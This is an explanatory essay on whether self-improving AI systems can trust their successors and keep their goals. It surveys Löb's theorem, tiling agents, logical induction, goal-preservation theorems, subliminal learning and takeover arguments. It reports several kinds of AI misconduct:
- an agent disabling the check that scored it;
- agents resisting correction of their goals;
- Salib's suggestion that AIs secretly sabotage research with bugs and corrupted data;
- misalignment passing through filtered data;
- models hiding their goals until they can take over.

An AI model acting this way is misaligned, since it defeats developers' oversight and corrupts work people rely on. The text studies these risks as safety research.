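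Some forecasts don't require knowing the system's goal. Arbital points out that a person who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess, without knowing what the machine was for, that its cables carried electricity efficiently. In a game as simple as noughts and crosses, even a superintelligence could not play better than a person who knows the best moves.

Forecasters of the transition are in a worse position than Deep Blue's opponents, because programmers gave Deep Blue its goal explicitly and nobody can read a language model's goals from its code. Today's systems also excel at some tasks and make basic mistakes on others, so a strange action might be either an insight or an error. Even a correct forecast can miss what matters. Anyone could have predicted that the Darwin Gödel Machine's scores would rise, but not that one agent would get a perfect score by disabling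 the check.

A system designing its successor has the same problem as these forecasters. According to Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, the designer has to approve the design without knowing the successor's exact actions. It therefore needs a general argument, such as that the successor will take only actions the successor itself has shown to be safe, rather than an argument that the successor will do X and that X is safe.

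Fallenstein and Soares (2015) argue in *Vingean Reflection* that the standard model of a rational agent doesn't fit this situation. In that model, an agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, a measure of how well things are likely to go. To evaluate building a successor, the agent would have to work out everything the successor would then do. Fallenstein and Soares instead study agents that reason with formal proofs, since one proof can cover infinitely many cases.

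### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a program that searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms describing the hardware, the initial code, the environment and the utility function. The machine switches to new code when it proves that

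expected utility of switching now > expected utility of continuing to search

The right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite the search might find later, so a machine that proves the inequality has also proved that it isn't worth waiting for something better. Schmidhuber therefore calls any rewrite justified by such a proof globally optimal.

The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent and that someone has formalized the utility function. The axioms also have to describe the hardware and the world correctly for the rewrite to be a good idea in practice. And the theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will find any rewrites. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements whose value it can't prove with the time and memory it has.

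Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine, partly because finding proofs takes so long. The initial search tries every possible proof-writing program and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. If programs can use ten instructions, one that is 30 instructions long gets a share of 1 in 10³⁰. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would take over 30,000 years to run a single step of that program. The machine could speed up its search, but it would first have to use the slow search to prove that the change was useful.

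The axioms are probably a harder problem. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the best strategy is to press a lever repeatedly, and the axioms and proofs can be short. But nobody knows how to write axioms from which a machine could prove that a new language model would do better research.

### Löb's theorem

A machine with unlimited time and perfect axioms would still face an obstacle, which comes from a theorem that the mathematician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let T be a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic. Write T ⊢ φ for "T proves the statement φ", and □φ for the same claim expressed inside T, as a statement about which proofs exist. Löb's theorem is:

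If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

In words, T can prove "if T can prove φ, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ. So T can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. If it could, it could prove every statement, including that 0 equals 1. This is surprising because mathematicians take it for granted that whatever they have proved is true.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

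1. Suppose T proves that if φ is provable, then φ is true.
2. Make a new system by adding the axiom "φ is false" to T. The new system proves that T does not prove φ.
3. If T does not prove φ, then adding "φ is false" to T causes no contradiction. So the new system has proved that it is itself consistent.
4. By Gödel's result, the new system must be inconsistent. So T contradicts "φ is false", which means that T proves φ.

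### Why an agent can't approve its own copy

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) defines an agent as "tiling" if it approves the construction of successors very similar to itself, which approve similar successors in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

Imagine an agent that controls a dam and must never let the reservoir overflow. It takes an action only after proving, in T, that the action is safe. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T, but finds proofs much faster. The obvious argument for approval goes like this:

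1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved in T that the action is safe. The first agent can establish this by reading the successor's code.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So every action the successor takes will be safe.

Löb's theorem blocks step 2. The first agent may be able to prove that a dangerous action, such as closing every gate in a storm, would cause a flood. But to approve the successor, it must also prove that the successor will never find a proof that closing the gates is safe. A proof of safety would contradict the first agent's own proof, so ruling one out means proving that T is consistent, which T can't do.

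The first agent could instead check each action the successor might take. But it would then have to do all the successor's thinking in advance, which Vingean uncertainty rules out if the successor is smarter.

The obstacle remains even if T is perfectly reliable and the successor is an exact copy of the first agent. A Gödel machine could face the same problem, because to prove that a rewrite is useful, it must account for what the new version will later do based on its own proofs.

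An agent that accepts only changes it can prove safe would have to reject nearly every successor worth building, including its own copy. People sometimes mistake this problem for a complaint that some safe changes have no safety proof. In an online debate, *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, a sceptic proposed accepting only changes that come with a proof of safety, and argued that losing a few good ones would not matter much. The reply was that the research on Löb's theorem starts from this proposal.

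### Running out of trust

An agent can trust a system weaker than its own. Level 0 is ordinary arithmetic plus facts about the dam. Level 1 adds the axiom that everything level 0 proves is true, level 2 adds the same axiom about level 1, and level 3 adds it about level 2. An agent that starts at level 3 can therefore begin a chain of up to three trusted successors, each one level weaker than the last.

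| Generation | Reasons at | Can approve a successor at |
|---|---|---|
| First | Level 3 | Level 2 or below |
| Second | Level 2 | Level 1 or below |
| Third | Level 1 | Level 0 |
| Fourth | Level 0 | None |

The fourth agent can still run the dam, but it can't approve a successor that works the way it does. Each generation can prove less than the last, even if it has faster hardware.

Starting at a higher level only delays the point at which the levels run out. A program that rewrote itself every minute would use up a million levels in under two years. Mathematicians can define an infinite level at which an agent could trust successors at every finite level, but the agent would still have to choose a finite level for its successor, and the levels would eventually run out from there.

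An agent can also trust its successors too much. Suppose somebody has to press a button eventually, and each day's agent may leave the job to the next if it can prove that the button will get pressed. An agent that fully trusted its successors' proofs could reason that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or prove that a later one will, so the button will get pressed even if it does nothing today. Every later agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox. A solution has to let agents trust their successors enough to build them without justifying this argument.

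### Using probabilities instead of proofs

Löb's theorem is about proof, so an agent that reasons with probabilities may be able to avoid it. But ordinary probability theory can't help directly, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Such a reasoner could never be unsure about a digit of π or what a smarter program would output.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it thinks for longer. It treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. If a share in a statement costs 30 cents and a share in its opposite costs 50, a trader can buy both for 80 cents and be sure of getting $1. A reasoner is a logical inductor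 if no trader with limited possible losses who computes reasonably quickly can make unlimited profits from such mistakes in its prices.

Logical inductors can handle self-referential sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a friend with a brain scanner who asks how likely you think this claim is: "At 10 tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80%." Becoming confident that the claim is true would make it false, and becoming confident that it is false would make it true. Over a series of such claims, a logical inductor's probabilities converge to 80%, until no efficient trader can predict whether the next one will fall above or below it. The inductor's estimates of its own probabilities can't be exact, but they become very accurate.

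A logical inductor also learns to trust its future beliefs, which requires more than agreeing with them on average. A reasoner might give a statement a 50% probability and expect to end up certain that it is true or certain that it is false, with equal chances. Its current belief would match the average of its expected future beliefs, but it could still believe that its future self would get the answer backwards. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a paper on the same algorithm, proves a self-trust property that rules this out. Roughly, if a logical inductor supposes that it will later give a statement a probability above 70%, then on that supposition it already gives the statement at least about 70%. It avoids paradoxes of self-reference by having only limited-precision access to its later beliefs.

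The inductor also partly solves the problem at the dam. It becomes nearly certain that arithmetic will not produce a contradiction in proofs up to any length that a computer program could specify. A real successor can write only finite proofs, so this is most of what the first agent would want to know about consistency. But the inductor never becomes certain that arithmetic is consistent in general, and even a consistent system can prove something false.

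The algorithm is unusable in practice. Garrabrant and colleagues describe its running time as "abysmal", and no method can calculate how long its beliefs will take to become good. It also doesn't make decisions. Its future self is smarter only because it has thought for longer, so the theorem doesn't give a developer grounds to trust a replacement model with a different design.

### Later results

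*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust in terms of decisions. An agent trusts a later agent if it wouldn't prefer to modify that agent when given the chance. The paper studies agents that follow updateless decision theory, which means they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in.

Their first theorem shows that an agent that chooses its whole plan at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided it isn't rewarded or punished for how it thinks. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes every decision in one calculation and so never has to trust a later self.

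An agent that makes one decision at a time is more realistic, but it can get stuck in a bad pattern. Suppose someone asks the agent twice to press a red or a green button, and erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for one of each. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red on the other occasion, pressing red is worth $4 on average and pressing green only $2. So it presses red both times and gets $5, when it could have earned $10 by rewriting itself to press green.

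The second theorem assumes that such traps don't occur. Demski and colleagues call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption", since it amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good. They then replace it with more detailed assumptions about how the agent reasons, but say that theorems of this kind are still far from giving much practical advice.

A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, removes the assumption that the agent knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. It uses a form of logical induction to show that, under certain conditions, any advantage the agent sees in modifying itself shrinks to zero on average over time. This is weak protection, because one disastrous modification in a million decisions would barely change the average.

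Other researchers have returned to checking proofs, which has become much more practical. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, describes a system in which a person or a language model proposes a change and supplies a proof that it preserves some property. A small, trusted program then checks the proof. In a working example, the system can modify the interpreter that runs its own programs. It accepted a change that made a number at the start of an expression multiply the numbers after it, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The change passed because everything that worked before works the same way, including (+ 1 2), which still gives 3. The system rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result.

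This is a real self-modifying system with a guarantee, but the guarantee covers only how an interpreter behaves, not whether a change has good effects in the world. Löb's obstacle doesn't stop the system, because the trust comes from outside it. The rules for accepting changes at one level can themselves change, but only with approval from the level above, and people have to trust the proof checker throughout.

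### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given property, if the property concerns what the program does and some programs have it while others don't. The theorem is sometimes cited as proof that nobody can ever verify a self-improving system.

No algorithm can correctly judge whether every program is safe. For any program P, one can write a second program that runs P and then opens the dam's gates in the middle of a storm. The second program is dangerous only if P finishes. A perfect safety checker would therefore reveal whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do that.

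So a self-improving system can't have a checker that gives the right answer for every possible successor, but it doesn't need one. It can use a checker that accepts some safe programs and rejects everything it can't decide, as Amin's does. It can also design a successor to be easy to check. For example, it's easy to see that a one-line program that prints "3" will never open the gates.

Schmidhuber considers an extreme reading of the theorem, under which a Gödel machine could prove only trivial improvements useful. He replies that much of what scientists find interesting is "trivial" in Rice's technical sense. He adds that the theorem concerns infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine deals with a limited number of events. This second point has less force in practice, because a finite number of situations can still be far too many to check.

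Probabilities also help here. A logical inductor can't determine for every program whether it finishes. But given an efficiently generated series of programs that all finish, long before it could run them, it learns to assign a high probability to their finishing. If the programs never finish and this can't be proved, the inductor still learns to assign a low probability to their finishing within any time limit it can compute.

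Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works on every program, but a careful designer can do without one. Löb's theorem remains an obstacle even when the designer has written the successor and understands its code completely.

### Testing successors

The main objection to this line of research is that real developers test a new model before using it, as people do with bridges, medicines and new employees, rather than prove that it is safe. Löb's theorem doesn't stop a company from approving a successor based on tests, and modern language models are so complicated that nobody can formally state what a proof of their safety would have to show.

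Fallenstein and Soares concede that real systems are unlikely to rely entirely on formal proofs, but they defend proofs as the best available model of abstract reasoning about a smarter system and hope that its lessons will apply more widely. Garrabrant and colleagues make a similar case by pointing to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which is impossible to compute but shares its basic idea with practical methods that combine many predictors. Neither argument shows that theory will help in time. The most practical result so far is Amin's, which does not address the problem of self-trust.

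The better reply is that test results apply only to cases like the ones tested. If a successor passes 3,000 tests with no failures, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 such cases. But a successor smarter than its testers may well reach situations they never thought of, and Vingean uncertainty makes it hard for them to predict which ones.

Proofs have a similar weakness, because their axioms may also be wrong about situations nobody anticipated. For example, a proof that a dam is safe is unreliable if its axioms underestimate the rainfall.

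Small risks also add up over many generations. If each approved successor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful flaw that the tests miss, the chance of at least one such flaw is about 1% after ten generations and 63% after a thousand. An AI company that releases a few generations of models a year would take a few years to reach ten, and its staff can look for problems between releases. A program that rewrote itself every minute would reach a thousand in less than 17 hours.

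## Would a self-improving system keep its goals?

Tests could miss a change of goals, because a successor with a new goal may behave just as its predecessor did until it gets a chance to pursue that goal. Some researchers expect a self-improving system to guard against such changes by itself, but it would protect bad goals as firmly as good ones.

### The argument for keeping goals

The best-known version comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in a conference volume in early 2008, he argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system would protect its goals from change unless its designers took care to prevent this. As premises and a conclusion, the argument goes like this:

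1. The system chooses the actions that it expects to serve its present goals best.
2. Changing its own software is one of those actions, and it affects everything the system does afterwards.
3. A future version with different goals would pursue those goals instead.
4. That would usually serve the present goals less well than a future version that shared them.
5. So the system has a reason to keep its present goals whenever it changes itself.

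For this to work, the system only has to act as if it were pursuing a goal; it doesn't need feelings. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, gives the example of an arsonist who tries to persuade a book-loving agent to burn books. Few changes could be worse by the agent's current values. Omohundro also expects such systems to study themselves closely and write down their goals before changing anything, so that later versions have a clear statement to work from.

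Premise 4 includes the word "usually" because Omohundro allows three exceptions. A system might have a goal about its own stored goal, for example that the number in a certain part of its memory should be zero. It might save valuable memory by deleting parts of its goal that it never expects to use. Or it might gain by letting others see it change its goal. For example, it could deter rivals from attacking by giving itself a real desire to retaliate and letting them inspect the new code. Omohundro considers the first two exceptions unlikely, but the third could matter if several AI systems were competing.

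Much also depends on what the goal is. Suppose a chess robot keeps a count of its wins, and its goal is to make that count as high as possible. It could then raise the count without playing. Omohundro thinks designers can avoid this by defining the goal in terms of what they want to happen in the world.

### Three kinds of agent

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the argument holds. At every step, their agent chooses both an action in the world and the utility function that its next version will have. They compare three ways of evaluating that choice:

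- A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by whatever utility function it will have at that moment.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function, but predicts the future as if it would go on choosing actions in the same way, whatever it did to itself.
- A realistic agent also judges the future by its current utility function, but correctly predicts how its changed self would behave.

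Their example is a chess program that is rewarded for winning. A bug in its text interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always gives the top score. Suppose it has ten games left, scores 1 for each win and expects to win six. With the new utility function, it would have no reason to look for good moves and would win only one game.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it | Result |
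|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Might do either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent counts all ten games as successes because its future self would count them that way. The ignorant agent expects to win six games either way, so it could ruin its own play by accident. Only the realistic agent sees that it would win fewer games and counts that as a loss.

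Everitt and colleagues prove the general versions. A hedonistic agent can do no better than to give itself a utility function that is always satisfied. If a realistic agent starts out acting optimally, every later version it creates will also act optimally by the original utility function. It may still rewrite itself, perhaps to run faster, but only in ways that don't make it worse at pursuing the original goal.

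They admit that the realistic agent succeeds almost by definition, since it is defined as maximising the original utility function. Their more useful finding is that a designer could easily build one of the other two agents by mistake. They warn that a system built to maximise its reward at each moment, as in reinforcement learning, could have the hedonistic agent's incentive.

A realistic chess agent would keep its utility function, but the theorem doesn't rule out another way to cheat. If the function counts reported wins, the agent might tamper with the chess program to make it report wins the agent didn't earn.

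Sometimes the designers want the goal to change. If they specified it wrongly, a realistic agent would resist their attempts to correct it. If they built the agent to learn better goals over time, it might modify itself to stop learning, because any later goal would be worse by the standard of its current one.

### How small errors can grow

No real system always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens to Everitt's result when an agent only comes close. Their agent may choose an action whose expected utility is up to ε (epsilon) below the best available. It also discounts the future, so that utility one step later counts for only γ (gamma) times as much. If the agent can modify itself, then by step t the expected utility it stands to lose from that point on can be as large as

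ε / γ^(t−1)

until it has lost everything there was to gain.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, and the agent can gain at most 1 per step. Then the most it can gain from any point onwards is 10, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

| Steps since the start | Largest possible loss from then on |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 22 | about 0.1 |
| 44 | about 1 |
| 66 | 10, which is everything |

At the start, the agent counts utility 66 steps away at less than a thousandth of its full value, so a change that would ruin everything from that point on lowers its calculated utility by less than 0.01, which is within its margin of error. By the time the loss arrives, a different version of the agent is choosing the actions. An agent with the same margin that couldn't modify itself would never fall more than 0.01 short of the best achievable utility.

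The result is more encouraging about wrong utility functions, wrong beliefs about the world and too much impatience, because self-modification doesn't increase the losses they cause. For example, if the agent always picks the action it judges best, but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 a step, it loses at most 0.2 from any point onwards, however often it has modified itself.

These are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time and that nobody corrects it, and they don't predict that every such agent would do this badly. The loss also grows more slowly in an agent that cares more about the future. With γ at 0.99, the loss takes about 229 steps to grow tenfold, instead of 22. The result still shows that Everitt's guarantee depends on perfect choices, because an agent that nearly always chose well could abandon its original goal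 after enough changes.

### Objections

Omohundro's argument assumes that a rational system must care about what happens to its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that it need not. Suppose a system that wants to make paper clips drops that goal on Tuesday. On Monday it was still working towards making them, and from Tuesday it no longer has the goal, so it never neglects a goal that it has at the time.

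The natural reply is that dropping the goal was itself an action. If the system chose to do this while its goal was still to make paper clips, and foresaw the result, it passed over an option that would have produced more paper clips, which a realistic agent would not do. The objection works better against a system that looks only one step ahead, or one whose goals change without its choosing.

Omohundro's claim is part of a broader idea called instrumental convergence, that very different goals call for many of the same means, such as staying switched on and gathering resources. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests this idea by asking what decision theory would recommend to an agent with random desires. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises the result, random desires make some choices more likely but guarantee none of them. Keeping one's desires is among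 the more likely choices, so the result supports Omohundro's claim as a tendency but not as a law.

Another difficulty is that most agents have more than one goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that self-preservation may help with one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole. The same is true of goal preservation. A system might want both to cure diseases and to accept correction from its developers. If the developers decide to change its medical goal, its goal of accepting correction is a reason to let them.

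Today's systems may not have goals that are stable enough to protect. A language model can behave very differently when a user rewords a request. Researchers test models for behaviour such as resisting shutdown, but *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) notes that such behaviour on a test doesn't show that the model has a matching internal goal or would act the same way elsewhere.

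A goal can also become unclear as a system learns more. Doctors once treated a stopped heart as death. Then ventilators kept hearts beating in people whose brains had died, and surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it. An AI system that aimed to prevent deaths and understood death as a stopped heart would have to decide what its goal meant once it learned this. Several answers could reasonably count as keeping the goal. Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this problem, because their utility function already scores every possible sequence of actions and observations, and nobody can write down a real goal that completely.

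Improvement may not happen inside a single agent. The engineer Eric Drexler has described advanced AI as a collection of services, each built for a limited task, in which no single system has to pursue its own goal. Tětek and colleagues list this among the main alternatives to their model, though they mention concerns that such systems could still become agents. AI companies today fall between the two, since AI agents do much of the work while people decide what to train the next model for. The next model's goals then depend on its training data and how its outputs are graded, and no system has to decide whether to keep its own goals.

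David Thorstad, another philosopher, doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion, because he thinks the idea depends on implausible assumptions about how fast AI systems could keep improving. If he is right, goals would have fewer generations to drift. But even a system that built only one successor could fail to pass on its goals.

These objections don't imply that a system whose goals changed would end up with better ones. People sometimes become kinder as they learn more, but *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that not everyone does, and that an AI system might change itself in ways people wouldn't like.

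### Why an AI system might refuse to improve itself

Omohundro and Everitt both describe systems that can choose their successors' goals. A developer who trains a neural network can't choose its goals this way, because training adjusts billions of numbers until the network scores well, and any goals it acquires are encoded somewhere in those numbers. An AI system that trained its successor would have the same problem. It could use exactly the same scoring rule it was trained with and still produce a successor with different goals.

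*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) illustrates this with an AI system rewarded for making paper clips. The system makes them by bending metal, and comes to value bending for its own sake. It then trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paper clips in moulds is faster, and comes to value casting. The factory's owner would be pleased with the higher output, but the first system would consider its successor a disaster and might have to compete with it for metal.

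Researchers have seen AI systems learn the wrong goal in this way. Salib describes one that got a reward for opening chests and needed a key for each. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When researchers put the system in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

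Salib, a law professor, concludes that a capable AI system would have the same reasons to fear a smarter successor as people do. Whether it refrained from building one would depend on the order in which AI systems learned to do three things: recognise the danger, improve AI, and give a successor the right goals. Salib thinks they will probably learn them in that order, since most people can understand the danger, few can improve AI, and nobody knows how to align it reliably. A system able to improve itself would then understand the danger but not yet know how to avoid it, so it would have reason to stop. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off at about human ability, at least if AI systems can influence it.

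Making the changes gradually might not help. Salib argues that a version whose goals had already drifted would want to keep its new goals.

So far, AI systems have not held back from AI research, and they do a growing share of it at companies such as Anthropic. This is only weak evidence against Salib's argument, because today's systems may not have the kind of goals it assumes, and people decide whether the research continues. But human control is also a problem for the argument, because if a model refused to help build its successor, the company would probably retrain it or use another one, and the research would be done by systems that didn't object.

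Salib suggests that AI systems might resist by secretly sabotaging the research, for example by adding bugs to code or corrupting data, and that this could save people from building a superintelligence. But the same sabotage could also ruin research into making AI safe, and people might not find out until they had relied on the results.

Salib's argument also applies less strongly to some ways of improving. A system could run on faster chips without any new training, which Salib accepts is relatively low-risk. It could make exact copies of itself, although a copy with the goal "maximise the metal that I bend" would compete with the original. In the growth model used to estimate the speed of the transition, more copies of the same AI researcher are enough to speed up progress. So a system that refused to build anything smarter than itself might still take part in an explosion.

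### Traits that pass through training data

A successor may also pick up traits that nobody meant to pass on. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that one model can acquire another's preferences from data that appear to have nothing to do with them, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment:

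1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. They throw away every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and the marks between them.
3. They train a "student" on the remaining answers. The student is a copy of the original model and never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student what its favourite animal is.

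The student often says cats. The usual explanation is that the teacher and student start with the same internal weights. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers moves its weights towards the teacher's, which also affects its answers to other questions. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that the original mathematical account assumes a single training step, whereas real training takes many.

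Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it a fragile side effect of LoRA, a training method that saves compute by leaving the original weights alone and training a small addition to them. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. In one test, a student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same background instructions as in training, but in only 13% when given none.

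In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find the effect when they trained all the weights of a small model. They also tested whether the teacher and student have to be the same model. This table shows how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every comparison student, and the typical size of the increase when it did.

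| Teacher and student | Share of runs | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

So the models don't have to match, but the effect is much weaker when they don't. This may be why *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between the OLMo and Qwen model families in tests with cats, dogs and tigers. Tang and colleagues had thousands of runs in which to find a small effect.

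The researchers also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that appeared just as often. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in one family of small models, but only 5% to 36% in another. A person checking the data would find nothing suspicious.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that bad behaviour spreads from teacher to student in a similar way to a fondness for cats. They trained teachers to give harmful answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice. They then had the teachers train students on unrelated, harmless requests, and filtered out any harmful answers. The teachers gave misaligned answers to 83% of test questions, compared with 7% for the original model. Students that imitated the teachers' filtered answers reached 58%. Other students wrote their own answers, and the teacher only scored how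 likely it would have been to write the same words. These students reached 67%. When the training requests were maths problems, the rate was about 25% for both kinds of student.

The second method matters for self-improvement because companies increasingly use one model to grade another's work. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that traits can also pass through the scores an AI judge gives during reinforcement learning, although it detected no transfer when the judge was based on a different model. A company could therefore reduce the risk by using a judge from another model family, but it would then be relying on a model it may know less well.

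More encouragingly, Askin and colleagues found that the students remained less misaligned than their teachers. When a well-behaved teacher trained a misaligned student, the student's behaviour returned almost to normal. All the models had originally received extensive safety training, which may have made good behaviour easier to restore.

Abilities can also pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student model answered a numerical prediction task in the right format in 3 of 3,000 attempts before training on unrelated text, and every time afterward. This worked only when the training included the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. The student learned nothing useful from the teacher's text alone.

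This is a poor way for a system to preserve its goals. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studied preferences for 30 colours and found that a student sometimes took on a related preference more strongly than the one its teacher had. A successor might acquire a goal close to its predecessor's but not the same. A successor trained from new starting weights might inherit hardly anything.

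### What is proved, argued and unknown

- Proved, for idealised agents: a realistic agent that always chooses the best action never makes a change that harms its original goal. An agent that makes small mistakes can eventually lose everything it valued by changing itself.
- Argued: advanced AI systems will behave enough like realistic agents to protect their goals, and will refuse to build successors they can't align. Experiments with today's models have not settled either claim.
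- Unknown: whether goals would survive many generations of training. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that research on subliminal learning looks at a single round, with one teacher and one student. Over ten rounds a trait might fade, persist or turn into something else. It is also unclear what the student learns. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that studies of preferences have used teachers that like the thing in question, so a student that names owls may have learned to prefer them or may just have owls on its mind. A teacher that hated owls would help to tell the two apart.

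## Do safety findings made before the transition hold after it?

Researchers have developed and tested safety methods on AI systems too weak to take control from people, whatever goals those systems had. If AI keeps improving, the same methods will have to work on systems that could take control. Some researchers consider this the central difficulty in making AI safe, while others expect it to shrink as AI improves in small steps.

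### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the problem of the "first critical try". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, and his argument goes roughly like this:

1. Developers can't train a dangerous system by letting it cause catastrophes and penalising it afterwards.
2. So they have to train and test weaker systems, or work in settings where a failure does little harm.
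3. Their methods then have to work on a stronger system, in conditions that nobody has tried.
4. If the methods fail there, there may be nobody left to learn from the mistake.

Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible, and expects that with unlimited retries people would work out which ideas succeed within a hundred years. But some faults may not appear until the first critical try, because a system has little reason to act against its developers until it predicts it would succeed. The argument depends on failure suddenly becoming irreversible at some point. Yudkowsky also expects sudden jumps in ability, which could expose many faults at once, but the argument doesn't require such jumps.

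In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI system becomes able to master fields far outside its training and its good behaviour fails to carry over. His version of the argument depends on this jump in ability. His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more surviving offspring, and did so by giving them appetites for food and sex. Once people could reason well enough to reach the Moon, they also invented contraception, which let them satisfy the appetite for sex without having children.

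Soares thinks abilities carry over better than goals because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, while nothing similar pulls a system towards the goals its developers want. Recursive self-improvement could cause the turn but isn't necessary, since people far outperform chimpanzees without redesigning their own brains.

Evolution is only one example, and developers, unlike natural selection, can foresee the problem and adjust their methods. Soares accepts that this gives them a better chance. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review, also presents the opposite case, that alignment carries over further than abilities do. It attributes part of the disagreement to how much each side expects people to supervise AI systems, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

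Soares's prediction is also hard to test in advance. He doesn't count a model's good answers to moral questions as much evidence against it, and admits that sceptics may stay sceptical until it is too late. But he says he might change his mind if AI passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn. Since 2022, AI systems have gone from answering questions to completing long research tasks, with no obvious collapse in their alignment. That should reduce confidence in Soares's version a little. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's, because none of these systems could have taken over.

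In 2025, the two men restated the argument in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's website summarises it in *A Closer Look at Before and After*: developers have to align AI before it can kill them or resist correction, and that alignment must still hold afterwards. This version requires only that AI becomes able to defeat people at some point, however gradually. In one of their analogies, a town tests a man by letting him pretend to be dictator, then gives him real power over the country. Even if the man hasn't changed, he now has a reason to misbehave that he didn't have during the test.

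### If each system is only a little stronger

Christiano (2018) makes the best-known case for gradual change in *Takeoff speeds*. He argues that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build a slightly worse version of AGI first, and that version would already transform the world. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he defined a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles in any single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would bring much faster growth than people are used to.

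Christiano was never certain that takeoff would be gradual, and he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He also never treated gradual progress as a guarantee of safety, as his recent warnings show.

In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025) objects that the book divides AI into two kinds, today's and superintelligence, when the evidence so far shows continuous growth, with different skills passing the human level at different times. He imagines a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and with more responsibility in the real world. If some of them began to pursue their own goals, they would make mistakes and people would notice. Barak thinks it very unlikely that every failure would stay hidden, because an early model would have to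 conceal its goals perfectly while still failing at other tasks, and be content to wait for a later model to act. He accepts that people might explain the failures away, but only by missing many chances to recognize the problem.

People would also have better AI to help with defence and research at each stage. Barak thinks that if superintelligence needed a completely different design from today's models, so that lessons didn't carry over, it would probably also take longer to arrive.

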